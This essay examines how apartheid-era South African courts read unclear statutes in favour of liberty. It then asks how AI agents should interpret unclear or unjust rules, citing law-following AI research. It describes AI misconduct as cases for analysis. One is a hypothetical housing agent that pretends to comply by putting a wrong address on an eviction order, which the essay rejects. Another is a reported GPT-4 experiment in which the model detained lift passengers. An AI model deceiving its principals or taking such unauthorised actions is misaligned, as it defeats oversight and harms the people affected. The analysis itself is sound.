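Botha has the stronger argument about the missing words, and it is hard to believe that the drafters left them out by accident. But under the presumption the majority had to decide whether Parliament had *clearly* taken away the courts' discretion, so it did not have to show that the omission was accidental. Leaving two words out of one paragraph is an indirect way to impose a type of prison sentence that none of the lawyers in the case could find anywhere else in South African law. Corbett, who gave the majority its third vote,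 admitted to "some hesitation" and called the issue finely balanced.

The judges reduced Toms's sentence to the nine months he had already served and sent Bruce's case back to the magistrate. The majority was open about what it had done, since Smalberger explicitly set out the presumption. Parliament was free to restore a fixed term, but a later version of the *Defence Act, 1957* contains the words "not exceeding" in the same paragraph.

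### The wording, the presumption or the judges?

Differences in the wording of the provisions explain much of the difference in outcomes. An officer who needed a "reason to believe" had to produce one, while an officer who needed only an opinion could say that he held it. The right to a hearing was upheld in *Blom*, where the Act did not mention it, but not in *Omar*, where it was expressly excluded. Rabie presided in *Hurley*, *Omar*, *Nkwentsha* and *United Democratic Front*, and the detainee won twice and the government twice, which suggests that his sympathies did not decide everything.

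But judges also disagreed about identical words. The Terrorism Act, and later section 29, denied outsiders any "official information" about a detainee. Judge Trengove in the Transvaal held that anything an official on duty learned from a detainee was official information. This would have kept a doctor's report of an assault from the detainee's family. In 1976 Judge Didcott in Natal disagreed and thought the content mattered too. He pointed out that, on Trengove's reading, a magistrate could not tell a detainee's wife that the rent was unpaid.

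The Appellate Division settled the matter in Didcott's favour in *Nkayi and Another v Head of the Security Branch* (1993). The parents of two young detainees, one of them 16, wanted the reports of the doctors and magistrates who had visited their children, because witnesses said the police had beaten the children. Kumleben, writing for a unanimous court, found that the phrase could have either meaning. He saw no sound reason to keep information about a detainee's health secret, since the visits were meant to protect the detainee.

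*Nkayi* is useful because counsel for the police quoted the test from *Rossouw*, under which a judge should favour neither the individual nor the executive and should look at the law's wording, circumstances and purpose. Kumleben did not reject the test, and he used it to reach a result that protected detainees. He also quoted Wigmore, the authority Rumpff had relied on in dissent in *Schermbrucker*. The judges of 1964 had used the same test to leave a man without books. Since the test gave such different results, it does not explain either of them, and they must have depended partly on what each judge was prepared to believe about Parliament. The date may also have mattered, because by February 1993 the government was negotiating the end of white rule.

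The judges don't divide neatly into liberals and conservatives, though. Trengove joined the judgment in *Hurley*, and Botha joined the judgments in both *Hurley* and *Nkayi*. The provincial courts had also once disagreed about the meaning of "liable to" in an ordinary criminal statute on stolen goods. Judges in the Transvaal, the Free State and the Cape held that the phrase let them decide whether to have an offender whipped, while those in Natal, later the most liberal bench in the country, held that whipping was compulsory.

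*Toms* is the best evidence that a presumption could change a result by itself. The dissenters read the same text as the majority, accepted the same sentencing principles and disliked the penalty just as much. The two sides differed on whether a judge should apply the presumption before or after comparing the neighbouring provisions. If the presumption had carried a little less weight with Corbett, he would probably have voted the other way, and Toms and Bruce would have lost on whether the prison terms were fixed.

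Separating the three explanations properly would require judges assigned by lot to decide cases with the same wording and facts. The emergency appeals do not meet this condition because the Chief Justice chose who heard them. The provincial courts are more promising because many of their judges interpreted the same regulations within a few months. One could also compare each judge's decisions in security cases with his decisions in tax and licensing cases, which judges went on hearing throughout the period. The Appellate Division had resolved an ambiguous penalty in a taxpayer's favour in 1952. If a judge regularly resolved doubts in favour of taxpayers and licence-holders but not detainees, even where the wording was equally ambiguous, neither the wording nor the presumption could explain the difference.

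## Whether liberty-favouring readings helped, and at what cost

A narrow reading could win a case but do little for other people living under the same Act, because the government could change the wording. In a recurring cycle, officials relied on a broad power, a court held that it did not reach that far, and Parliament or a minister extended it in plainer words. The new words excluded the presumption, so the next person in the same position had no argument. Dyzenhaus adds that only a minority of judges read statutes narrowly. Most of them sat in the lower courts, and the Appellate Division often overruled them before Parliament had to act.

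The government answered *Lusu* with the 1953 Act within the year, and *Rikhoto* with an amendment about three months later. But it did not always amend the law. It left the word "may" in place after *Govender*, and prosecutions in Johannesburg stopped. It had little need to amend section 29 after *Hurley*, because three weeks later the emergency regulations let the police detain people on the basis of an opinion.

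The government also used a different power after losing a case about the police notice of April 1987, which had made it "subversive" to encourage people to join campaigns for detainees. Ellmann reports that a court declared the notice invalid after eighteen days. The emergency under which the police had issued it ended that June, and the government never reissued it under the new emergency. By the time the Appellate Division upheld the notice in September 1988, it had presumably expired. The first ruling protected people from prosecution under the notice but could not protect the organisations they belonged to. Before the appeal decision, the government had prohibited the Release Mandela Campaign, the Detainees' Parents Support Committee and fifteen other organisations from doing anything at all.

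### Futile, or embarrassing to the government?

Wacks took the cycle as a reason for despair, and the early history partly supports him. Jerome Frank, an American judge, thought courts could sometimes stop an evil trend early. Yet in a passage that Dugard quotes, Frank would not say with certainty that the South African decisions of the early 1950s would have survived even if a bill of rights had supported them.

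Liberty-favouring readings did help some people, so "futile" is too strong. Even after the 1983 amendment, Rikhoto and workers like him kept their own right to stay in the cities. People also benefited between a ruling and the government's response, because a few months without a conviction or an eviction mattered a good deal to them.

On the more hopeful interpretation, narrow readings forced the government to state its injustice openly. As Dyzenhaus describes it, Parliament had to say explicitly that it was not treating certain people as free and equal, or explicitly stop the courts from reviewing what officials did to them. Having to do so would deter only a government that feared somebody's disapproval. In 1953 the voters who counted were white, and they re-elected a government that had campaigned against the judgment in *Lusu*, so openness lost the National Party little of their support.

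The 1987 notice is better evidence for the hopeful view. Its detail let the press report exactly what it seemed to forbid. Before anyone challenged it in court, the Commissioner of Police told reporters that it did not prohibit prayers for a detainee's release at a genuine religious gathering, or requests to the authorities to free someone. Ellmann points out that the notice's wording could have covered most of this. So the government narrowed the notice under public pressure, but this is only one example, and the police kept the broad wording.

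### What counts of cases can show

Individual cases can support either view, so it would help to know how often each side won. *Judging in Black and White* (Haynie, 2003) analyses all the reported decisions of the Appellate Division from 1950 to 1990, combining case studies with statistical analyses of the court, its judges and changes over time. A later article that Haynie co-wrote cites the book for the finding that the court deferred to the government in most major disputes after the 1950s. In that decade, the government enlarged the court from six judges to eleven and filled the new seats with Afrikaners.

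That finding fits the cases, but counting wins and losses cannot isolate the presumptions' effect, because appeal cases are not a random sample of disputes. Lawyers mostly bring cases they think they might win, and prosecutors can drop those they expect to lose. In South Africa, lower-court judges were also supposed to refuse leave to appeal unless the appellant had a reasonable chance of success.

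If judges began to apply the presumption of liberty more generously, lawyers would bring weaker cases and officials would concede the stronger ones. The share of appeals that the government won might hardly change, even though many more people were safe from prosecution. *Govender* had an effect of this kind. A ruling that ends prosecutions in a city leaves researchers no later cases there in which to observe its effect. A simple count of decisions gives *Govender* the same weight as a dispute over a single family's permit.

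Figures on political trials have similar problems. Ellmann used a list of trials that finished between October 1988 and February 1989, in which about two-thirds of the people charged were acquitted or had the charges withdrawn. The share falls to about two-fifths without the trials in the supposedly independent homelands, which included one very large trial. Slightly less than one-seventh of all those charged were acquitted, and the state could again charge those whose charges had been withdrawn. The list also does not separate defendants who won on the meaning of a statute from those who won because the evidence was poor.

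### The emergency team

The most striking evidence on what made a difference is about how judges were assigned to cases. The Appellate Division normally heard civil appeals, including those about emergency powers, in panels of five chosen by the Chief Justice. Ellmann's book on the emergency, *In a Time of Trouble* (1992), examined who sat on these appeals under Chief Justice Rabie, and Mureinik (1994) summarises the findings in a review, *Emerging from Emergency*. Although the court had well over a dozen members, the same five judges, including Rabie, held a majority on every emergency panel and wrote all the principal judgments. Ellmann called them the "emergency team". After one judge from outside the group dissented in an emergency case, he did not sit on another until Rabie had gone.

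If a chief justice drew panels by lot from a court of seventeen, any given group of five would hold a majority on only about one panel in nine, so chance is a poor explanation for a majority on every panel. Rabie also stopped using the dissenter, who had just learned the subject. That is hard to reconcile with the more innocent explanation that he wanted related cases to go to judges who knew it.

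In *Minister of Law and Order v Dempsey*, one of the team's decisions, police had detained a nun for trying to hold back a policeman who assaulted a mourner while breaking up a funeral gathering. South African courts had long treated any interference with personal liberty as unlawful until the person responsible justified it. The court nevertheless held that whoever sought her release had to prove that the officer who detained her had abused his discretion. This is very difficult to prove when the officer need not give his reasons.

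Michael Corbett succeeded Rabie in 1989 and chose judges from the whole court to hear emergency cases. According to Mureinik, the court then overruled *Dempsey*, set aside a press censorship order and struck down restrictions imposed as a condition of a detainee's release. It also required hearings before a wider range of official decisions. Ellmann called the change a "velvet reform", because Corbett's court was reluctant to reverse its predecessors too visibly. It refused to overrule *United Democratic Front*, the decision on vague emergency regulations.

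*Dempsey* gives the best comparison, since the court answered the same question twice. The rule that a detainer must justify a detention was already old when Rabie's court declined to apply it, and different judges with the same rule available reached the opposite result. This suggests that which judges sat mattered at least as much as which presumptions were available. Doctrine still had some influence, because precedent constrained Corbett's court in *United Democratic Front*, and the emergency team itself occasionally ruled for detainees.

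The timing weakens the comparison. Corbett took over just as white politicians were beginning to consider a settlement, and Ellmann himself thinks some judges may have followed their lead. Rabie's five judges might also have softened if they had stayed together until 1990.

### Did other chief justices choose their panels?

Hausegger and Haynie (2003), in *Judicial Decisionmaking and the Use of Panels*, looked for the same practice across four decades and compared South Africa with Canada. For every panel in a published Appellate Division decision from 1950 to 1990, they listed all the judges then on the court and recorded whether the Chief Justice had picked each one. This gave 39,200 observations, one per judge for each panel. They measured each judge's outlook by how often he voted for the accused in criminal cases, then calculated how far he was from the Chief Justice on that measure.

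Across all cases, chief justices were slightly more likely to pick judges who differed from them, but in cases on civil rights and liberties they seemed to prefer judges like themselves. The effects were small. On the article's estimates, a judge ten percentage points away from the Chief Justice had about 7 per cent lower odds of selection for a rights case, and about 6 per cent higher odds for any other case. The evidence that the two kinds of case differ is also fairly weak. If there were no difference, chance would still produce one this large in the expected direction about six times in a hundred.

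The measure of outlook is rough as well. Fewer than 5 per cent of the criminal cases involved apartheid statutes, so the measure mostly reflects how judges treated ordinary defendants. It also counts a judge much more liberal than the Chief Justice the same as one much more conservative. Hausegger and Haynie note that their South African results depend more on the later decades, as one would expect if Rabie chose panels by outlook more than other Chief Justices did. But they did not test whether the choice of panel changed who won.

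They also report Christopher Forsyth's older claim that Centlivres, the Chief Justice when the court decided *Lusu*, had kept the judges who were there before the court's enlargement apart from the new appointees, as a "first team" and a "second team". If Forsyth is right, a liberal chief justice managed his panels too, and some of the court's best-known resistance in the 1950s may also have depended on which judges sat.

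Researchers could separate the judges' influence from that of the presumptions by comparing similar urgent applications under the same wording in a provincial court, if a roster fixed in advance decided which judge was on duty. They would then have to find out whether, after judgment, a detainee went home or the police rearrested him under another power, how long a family kept its house, and how many similar prosecutions the state dropped.

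Historians have done part of this for an earlier period. ‘A small measure of fairness’, an article that Eastman co-wrote, examines hundreds of criminal reviews and appeals from 1919 to 1938 and finds that the standard of fairness Africans received varied considerably. Reviews are especially useful because many of a magistrate's sentences went to a judge automatically, whether or not the accused had a lawyer or any hope of winning. A similar study of the apartheid years would avoid much of the selection problem.

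### Did decent rulings prop up apartheid?

Even if the readings helped the people who won, they may have harmed everyone else by making the system look fair. Cameron made this charge in a submission on the judiciary under apartheid, which Dyzenhaus quotes. He called the complicity of every judge who held office "incontestable" and said that lawyers who had fought apartheid in court were complicit too, because their participation lent the legal system "respectability and plausibility". Dyzenhaus agrees that human rights lawyers in an unjust state cannot avoid this, because their defeats show that the government's acts are lawful and their victories support its claim to respect the law.

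This is partly a claim about what people believed, and there is some polling on that. Ellmann (1995), in *Law and Legitimacy in South Africa*, used surveys of public confidence in institutions by the polling company Markinor. In 1981, 49 per cent of urban Africans had little or no confidence in the legal system, compared with 68 per cent for the police and 75 per cent for Parliament. In late 1990, 63 per cent had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the legal system, but by 1993 about 61 per cent had little or none.

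The judges probably deserve little credit for the rise. Confidence in Parliament more than doubled over the same period, even though Africans still could not vote for it, and the 1990 poll came a few months after Nelson Mandela's release from prison. The gap between the legal system and the other two institutions is more informative because it appeared in all three polls. But *Govender* and Rikhoto's final victory cannot have created that gap, since it already existed in 1981, before either of them. Ellmann suggests other reasons for it, including fear of crime and the value people placed on a chance to speak and be heard.

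The question was also ambiguous. Interviewers probably often used African languages, and a black South African scholar told Ellmann that a likely translation of "legal system" might have made people think of law in general. A January 1988 survey of 677 adults in two townships near Durban asked more specifically whether the courts treated everyone justly. Only 29 per cent agreed, 27 per cent disagreed, and the rest were neutral. As Ellmann says, this shows some legitimacy, though only a modest amount.

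Ellmann replies that such legitimacy attached to the courts, not to apartheid. No judgment slowed the opposition, and he finds it absurd to suppose that black South Africans watched a trial full of damning evidence about apartheid and concluded that the whole system must be acceptable. The polls fit this reply. Africans rated the courts well above the Parliament whose Acts the courts applied, and in surveys from 1985 and 1987 between 40 and 45 per cent of urban Africans approved of armed struggle. Ellmann also thinks that respect for courts was worth having once apartheid ended. In 1996 the new Constitutional Court refused to approve the draft constitution, and the elected assembly revised it.

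The reply is less convincing about white South Africans. In 1981, 81 per cent of them had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the legal system. If an occasional liberal judgment helped them feel that they lived under the rule of law, it may have made apartheid easier to support, and a poll of Africans would not show that. But the same regard for law also restrained the government. Ellmann argues that the courts did not become as bad as those of Nazi Germany mainly because whites continued to value law, for a mixture of good and bad reasons.

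Cameron accepted that liberty-favouring readings did both good and harm. He argued that law could enforce an unjust system effectively only if it really was partly just, as it claimed, and that legal challenges to apartheid's extremes had "kept legal values alive". Whether the good outweighed the harm depends on what would have happened if the liberal judges had left. Dugard thought that isolated resignations would have been meaningless and that it was fanciful to hope for more than a handful. Nobody can test this, because no sitting judge resigned for openly political reasons during apartheid.

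## Whether an AI should read unclear rules in favour of liberty

Judges made only a small share of the decisions about people under the apartheid statutes. Clerks, police officers and township administrators made the rest when they stamped a permit or signed a notice to leave. A government could now give much of that work to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) lists powers such agents might hold, including deciding who qualifies for benefits, starting legal proceedings and giving orders to police officers. Some of the rules an agent applies will have two reasonable readings, and somebody has to decide how it should choose between them.

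### Following the law when the law is unjust

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. They fear "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to the person they work for and obey the law only when breaking it might get that person into trouble. A would-be dictator today needs soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse, and AI henchmen would remove that obstacle.

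The proposal protects people from officials who break the law, but it does much less for people whom the law itself oppresses. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law sometimes compels immoral acts, and they do not want it to be the only constraint on an agent. They are also open to letting agents take some risk of breaking the law, partly because legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. But they prefer law to a developer's values mainly because law has more legitimacy in a republic, where legislation needs broad agreement and courts protect basic rights. Apartheid South Africa had neither safeguard, so this argument for obedience would not have applied there.

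Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) address unjust law more directly in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. Legal alignment means designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods, and they present it as a minimum standard, not a complete ethics. They ask what a system should do about laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, citing Robert Cover on slavery and Dyzenhaus on discrimination. They answer that "a robustly aligned AI system will not comply with such laws". They are less sure about laws that are not openly immoral, such as a tax that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it. They also warn that systems that choose which laws to follow could make the law more ambiguous, undermine its equal application and eventually erode the rule of law.

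The refusal and the warning are compatible if somebody other than the system decides which laws are unacceptable. Kolt and colleagues mention international human rights law as a possible standard. A developer could use it to draw up a short list of laws that no system should help to enforce, which would surely include the Group Areas Act. But the system would still need another way to decide how to read an unclear law that is not on the list.

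### Ways of reading an unclear rule

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss two ways an AI agent could interpret unclear law, without settling on either. The agent could rely on its own legal judgment, but this might lead it to "radically unorthodox legal conclusions", and acting on them could destabilise the legal order. Or it could predict what a court would decide and act on that, so long as it did not count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence. They find prediction more appealing, but note that many rules binding the executive will probably never come before a court.

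The South African cases suggest a further problem with prediction. An agent that predicted the courts' decisions in 1981, the year before *Govender*, would have drafted an eviction order in every Group Areas case. Its predictions would have been accurate, even though the Act already used the word "may". Where an ouster clause barred the courts from reviewing a case, the agent would have had no decision to predict.

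Kolt and colleagues propose that AI systems use lawyers' methods of interpretation on developers' instructions as well as on statutes. In one of their examples, a user asks a system to use public information to identify who runs some anonymous social media accounts. The system's standing instructions say only "respect privacy". The system would interpret that instruction in light of its purpose and similar earlier cases.

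Reading a rule by its purpose works well when the purpose is to protect somebody. In *Rossouw* the purpose was coercive, and following it helped the police. Kolt and colleagues include both this method and reading a rule by its ordinary words in the list they offer designers. Neither method favours liberty by itself, so a designer who wants a system to favour liberty has to add a presumption.

Kolt and colleagues also want systems to respect the spirit of the law and not look for loopholes. This is a problem for anyone who admires the judgments that favoured liberty. The government would have regarded the court's reading of the ouster clause in *Hurley* as a loophole, and that reading did go against what the drafters had wanted. A system that always followed the letter and spirit of a security statute would often have sided with the police.

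Developers' own documents, as Kolt and colleagues describe them, leave much of this open. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, requires compliance with applicable law and ranks instructions in a "chain of command". The ranking determines whose words prevail, much as parliamentary sovereignty did, but not what unclear words mean. Kolt and colleagues complain that the guidance on a principle like "uphold fairness" consists of a few short scenarios. They say that Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude contained conflicting values and gave little help in resolving the conflicts, a problem the 2026 version tries to fix.

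Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, come closest in this literature to proposing a presumption. They want AI systems to be as competent as possible within the constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. These constraints can conflict when a law requires a system to leave something out, as the European "right to be forgotten" does. Their solution is "the narrowest legally available reading plus disclosure". The system obeys the law, reads it as narrowly as it honestly can, and tells the user that a legal requirement has affected the answer. If the law forbids telling the user, the developer publishes a general description of the kinds of legal limits it applies. If a law requires the system to assert something false, the system should refuse.

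Kazeev and Phan propose that an AI read unclear rules in favour of liberty when those rules restrict information. They do not propose this for evictions or detention, but the approach seems easy to extend, and they also say that respect for the rule of law does not mean blind obedience to every statute. Their approach resembles that of the better South African judges, who read apartheid statutes narrowly and published their reasons.

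### The case for a presumption

If an AI agent has to act on an unclear rule and nobody has chosen a default reading, its interpretation will depend on accidents of training or on how the user happened to phrase the request. The interpretation may also vary from one run to the next, because language models generate text partly at random, and Kolt and colleagues worry that this will make official decisions more arbitrary. A published presumption would reduce the variation. Legislators would also know what they need to write if they want a different result, as South African drafters did after *R v Sachs* and *Ngwevela*.

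The common-law presumption of liberty protected people from those who held power over them. A developer could take "liberty" to mean the user's freedom to get whatever he asks for, or the system's own freedom from restrictions, but the rule has little to do with either. An AI agent working for a housing department holds the kind of power the rule was meant to check. It is in the position of the official who signs the notice, not the judge who reviews it, so to favour liberty it would have to read its own powers narrowly. Reading the limits on those powers narrowly would have the opposite effect.

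An AI that applies the presumption by reading its own powers narrowly needs less latitude than critics might fear. It only declines to act until someone with authority confirms that it should, whereas a judge who reads a minister's power narrowly overrules someone else. A mistaken delay is also easier to correct than a mistaken eviction. A department can issue the order a week later, but a family that has lost its home may not get it back.

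When an unclear rule is the user's own instruction, it is clearly best for the agent to ask what it means. Human agents sometimes have a legal duty to seek clarification, as Kolt and colleagues note, though a judge could not ask Parliament what a statute meant. Asking works less well when the rule is a statute that limits the user. If an agent asks a police colonel whether "reason to believe" requires actual grounds, he will probably say no, and an agent that always accepted the user's answer would favour the executive more than most of the judges did.

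### The case against

A clever reader can find a second meaning in almost any sentence. Judge Botha accused the majority in *Toms*, three experienced judges, of doing this. Legal skill does not remove the danger and may increase it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in the spring of 2025. A system that good could write a respectable argument for ignoring any rule its training had disposed it against. *Law-Following AI* raises the same worry, that people would need a way to tell a good-faith reading from a rationalisation.

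An AI's reading would also spread much further than a judge's. Trengove and Didcott disagreed about "official information" in the 1970s, so the Appellate Division could later choose between two developed positions. If thousands of offices use the same model, they will all get the same reading at once, and a rival reading may never develop. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) warns that legal doctrine could become centralised and brittle, and that AI agents could easily reshape it.

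O'Keefe and colleagues see a related risk if the agents all follow court rulings, because a single trial judge could change the behaviour of them all. They suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges drawn at random from across the country. Random selection would also have prevented Chief Justice Rabie's "emergency team".

But scale is a problem for harsh readings too. The pass laws did harm even when overworked officials missed people. Kolt and colleagues point out that legislators usually write laws expecting only partial enforcement, and the workshop proceedings raise the possibility of automatic monitoring giving force to rules that officials rarely apply. An agent that never tired and read every doubtful power broadly could do great harm without breaking any law. The scale argument therefore applies to both defaults, and it shows that the choice between them is important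 enough to need a more public process than a company's internal decision.

The most serious objection concerns authority. South African judges took the presumption of liberty from the law reports, and Parliament could exclude it. A developer's presumption would come from an unelected company and might apply in countries whose courts have never accepted it. The developer could instead use the presumptions that local courts already apply and leave out its own preferences. That would answer most of the objection in a country with decent courts, but if the courts had stopped protecting people, the system would repeat their failure and treat *Rossouw* as a precedent to follow.

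In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) raises a technical doubt about whether developers can durably build legal compliance into an AI system. If they cannot, a presumption of liberty written into the system's instructions might fail in the cases where it was inconvenient, and the people relying on it might not notice.

### How an AI differs from a judge

A judge holds an office. The law gives him jurisdiction over a dispute, he swears an oath, and the parties have to accept his answer unless they appeal. An AI agent has only the tasks that somebody gives it. Better design cannot give it a judge's authority, because that authority comes from law. A legislature could give an agent a defined role, and O'Keefe and colleagues propose making agents "legal actors" with duties but no rights of their own. Until that happens, an agent's reading of a statute is at most a recommendation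 to an official, and the agent should present it as one.

The difference over published reasons is easier to reduce. Developers can make a system record its interpretation, the rule it relied on and the alternatives it rejected, and workshop participants discussed using such records to let people contest decisions. But the records may be inaccurate. Kolt and colleagues say that current methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning are often unreliable and may not capture why it produced an answer. Judges also often deliberately leave part of their reasoning out of their opinions, according to research cited in the proceedings.

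An AI's sincerity may even be easier to check than that of a judge such as Ogilvie Thompson, who could not be made to decide the same case afresh with a detainee he liked. Kazeev and Phan suggest putting the same question to a system in different forms to see whether its stated confidence follows its internal probabilities or the user's approval. An auditor could test a presumption in a similar way by running a thousand case files twice and changing only the occupant's identity.

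A person who lost before a judge knew that a decision had been made and usually knew where to challenge it. Somebody who receives a letter from a housing department may not know that an AI read the statute, let alone that it chose between two readings. Designers can largely fix this by making the agent state its reading on the document, stopping the order from taking effect until a named official approves it, and letting the recipient appeal to a human tribunal. These steps take time, and a department that bought the system to save time will be tempted to turn them off.

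Judges also inherited their presumptions from a single legal system, through training and precedent. A language model has learned from the case law and statutes of many countries, so it has probably absorbed presumptions that conflict. Some of them favour the state, as the one in *Mapheele* did. Somebody has to choose which ones apply, and that choice can be more explicit than it ever was for judges, provided the developer is willing to publish it. Kolt and colleagues want outsiders to have a right to see the specifications and standing instructions that developers actually use.

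Accountability is the hardest difference to remove. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of an American prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note. The prisoner misses medicine he needs, which permanently damages his eyesight. He can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay. If the warden is an AI agent, it is not a "person" he can sue. In the example, the state itself is immune and the medical staff are not liable because the agent deceived them, so the prisoner gets nothing.

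The agent's design can make such an act less likely, but people harmed by it can sue someone only if the law allows it. Some workshop participants worried that treating the agent as a legal actor would weaken accountability by drawing attention away from its developer. It seems better to hold the department responsible for every reading its agent adopts, so that it has a reason to find out what those readings are.

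### An eviction list

Suppose a city's housing law says officials "may" evict anyone who occupies public housing without a valid permit. The law does not mention hardship or discriminate on its face. The housing department gives an AI agent a list of 400 occupants with expired permits and tells it to draft an eviction order for each. One file concerns a woman with two children. Her permit expired three weeks ago, and her renewal application is waiting in the department's queue.

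The agent could read the provision narrowly and say that it is doing so. It would draft the order, mark it as not ready to sign, and tell the official that "may" gives him a choice, that the file does not show he has made one, and that the renewal is pending. It could add that he probably ought to ask where the family would go. The word "may" supports telling him he has a choice, but the question about the family goes beyond the text, as Goldstone's list of inquiries did in *Govender*, so the agent should say so and cite any local authority for it. If the official replies that he has considered the file and wants the order, the agent should finish it, because continuing to demand inquiries would be refusing while claiming to interpret.

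The agent could also refuse openly, saying that it will not help evict this family and that the department must draft the order itself. This is honest but hard to justify here, because Kazeev and Phan treat refusal as a fallback for when there is no acceptable way to do the task, and in this case there is one. Refusal might also leave the woman worse off, because a hurried clerk could draft the order without noticing the pending renewal.

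Third, the agent could pretend to comply. It reports that all 400 orders are ready but puts a wrong address on hers so that it will fail. The family keeps its home for now, and the official believes the job is done.

The five tests for telling an interpretation from disguised disobedience give these results:

| Test | Declared narrow reading | Open refusal | Pretended compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
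| Can the words bear it? | Yes for the official's choice, arguably for the inquiry into hardship | The agent offers no reading | No reading of "may" permits a false address |
| Did the law already recognise the rule? | Yes, if local courts require officials to use their discretion | The agent relies on no legal rule | No |
| Does the agent give its real reasons? | Yes, if its records match its explanation | Yes, on the same condition | No |
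| Would it do the same for people it opposes? | An auditor can swap the occupants and see | An auditor can check this too | Only someone who already suspects a problem would check |
| Can a higher authority reverse it? | Yes, and the official can do so at once | Yes, by giving the work to someone else | Not until somebody finds the error |

Open refusal is undisguised disobedience, so it does badly on the first two tests only if one treats it as an interpretation. Pretended compliance fails every applicable test, even if the woman deserves to stay.

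There seems to be sufficient reason to rule out deception by an AI, without the exception for atrocities that Ellmann allowed his German judge. The judge made one decision about facts he could see, whereas a developer who builds in the exception adopts a policy for every case that a system *classifies* as an atrocity. Some of those systems will be wrong, or a user will have fooled them, and officials could no longer trust any order without checking it. Ruling deception out has a real drawback, because a regime intent on persecution can replace a system that refuses openly, and the refusal may then save nobody.

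The answer depends on the law's wording. If the city's law used the words "must evict", the agent could still point out the pending renewal, but it could not honestly claim that the official had a choice. If the law also reserved the housing for one race, Kolt and colleagues' answer would apply, and the agent should openly refuse the whole list.

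## How language models handle unclear and unjust rules

The housing agent would have to notice that "may", unlike "must", leaves the official a choice, and then report honestly which reading it had used. Researchers tested parts of this task in experiments published in 2025 and 2026, mostly on models that developers have since replaced.

### Disagreement over what a rule requires

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm by doing nothing. A passenger had told GPT-4 that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked for the lobby, GPT-4 closed the doors and kept them in the lift, reasoning that imprisonment would harm them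 less than going out. The laws did not mention detention, but GPT-4 inferred a power to detain from their purpose, much as judges did with security statutes.

That was a single conversation, so He and colleagues also measured how often models disagree about written rules. They took 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and 5,000 real chatbot conversations, and asked other models whether the chatbot's response complied with a given principle. They scored disagreement as the Shannon entropy of the answers, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of "yes" answers. The score is 0 when all the models agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 1 when they split evenly.

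The panel consisted of five models from three families. In a preliminary run on 1,000 conversations, at least one model disagreed with the others more than half the time on 20 of the 56 principles. This happened over 85 per cent of the time on a principle requiring responses to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality". Some of that disagreement was probably because the principle fits most conversations badly. For example, a recipe does not recognise anyone's equality, but few people would say it violates the principle.

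The researchers then tried two remedies from legal systems. Courts use canons of interpretation to limit a judge's choices, so the researchers gave all five models the same interpretive strategy. They wrote twelve of these: a narrow reading, a broad reading and ten canons from a well-known American handbook, such as giving words their ordinary meaning. On the five most disputed principles, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no strategy. Nearly every strategy helped with a principle about not making assumptions about the user, but only one did more good than harm for a principle about desiring humanity's benefit.

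The other remedy was to rewrite the rule, as a legislature or regulator might. One model applied all twelve strategies to each conversation, as if it were twelve interpreters, and a smaller model redrafted five principles to reduce the disagreement. Average disagreement fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. If one interpreter in twelve dissented in every conversation, the average would be 0.41.

Some of the new rules changed the meaning of the originals. Seven people compared the two and rejected the versions produced by simply prompting a model to redraft. In one of these, a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity had become a requirement to include a safety-promoting song or rhyme. Versions from a model trained to avoid large edits did much better, but one that passed had changed a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture into a duty not to "promote or condone" it. A response that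 never mentions torture satisfies the new rule but arguably not the old one, so some of the extra agreement arose because the new rules required less.

Interpreters can also agree on a bad reading. The magistrates who ordered evictions automatically before *Govender* would have scored close to zero on this measure of disagreement. None of the twelve strategies was a presumption of liberty, and the principles governed what a chatbot may say rather than what an official may do to somebody. The five models leaned towards broad readings when they had no instructions. A broad reading of a limit on a model makes the model more cautious, but a broad reading of a power to evict would make it less cautious, so the result does not show which way a housing agent would lean.

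### Words and purposes

When a rule's wording and purpose conflict, models seem to give weight to both. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) tested 13 models in five experiments. They used everyday rules, such as a restaurant's ban on dogs that the owner introduced to stop noisy interruptions. A well-trained guide dog violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, and a squawking parrot does the reverse. In the first experiment, 115 people and four models, each run repeatedly, rated whether somebody had broken the rule.

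Half of them saw published examples, which the models might have memorised, and half saw new ones written after the models' training data ended. Words and purpose both affected every model's ratings on both sets, and the words usually had the larger effect. Both people and models gave the words somewhat less weight in the new examples, which the researchers had not expected. In a follow-up with four newer, smaller models, the correlation with human ratings was typically about 0.9.

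Nunes and colleagues also varied how much five models reasoned before answering. This made no detectable difference for most of them, though Claude Sonnet 5 gave the words a little less weight when it reasoned for longer.

This is good evidence that models can tell the words of a rule from its purpose, but not that they would handle *Rossouw v Sachs* well. Keeping a restaurant quiet is a harmless aim, while the 90-day law aimed to make detainees talk, and a model that gave weight to that purpose might deny them books. The form of the question may also matter. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that, on questions about the ordinary meaning of legal terms, the most advanced models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones but can still give implausible answers when they must say yes or no. An agent filling in a permit form often has to give a yes-or-no answer.

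### Models deciding legal cases

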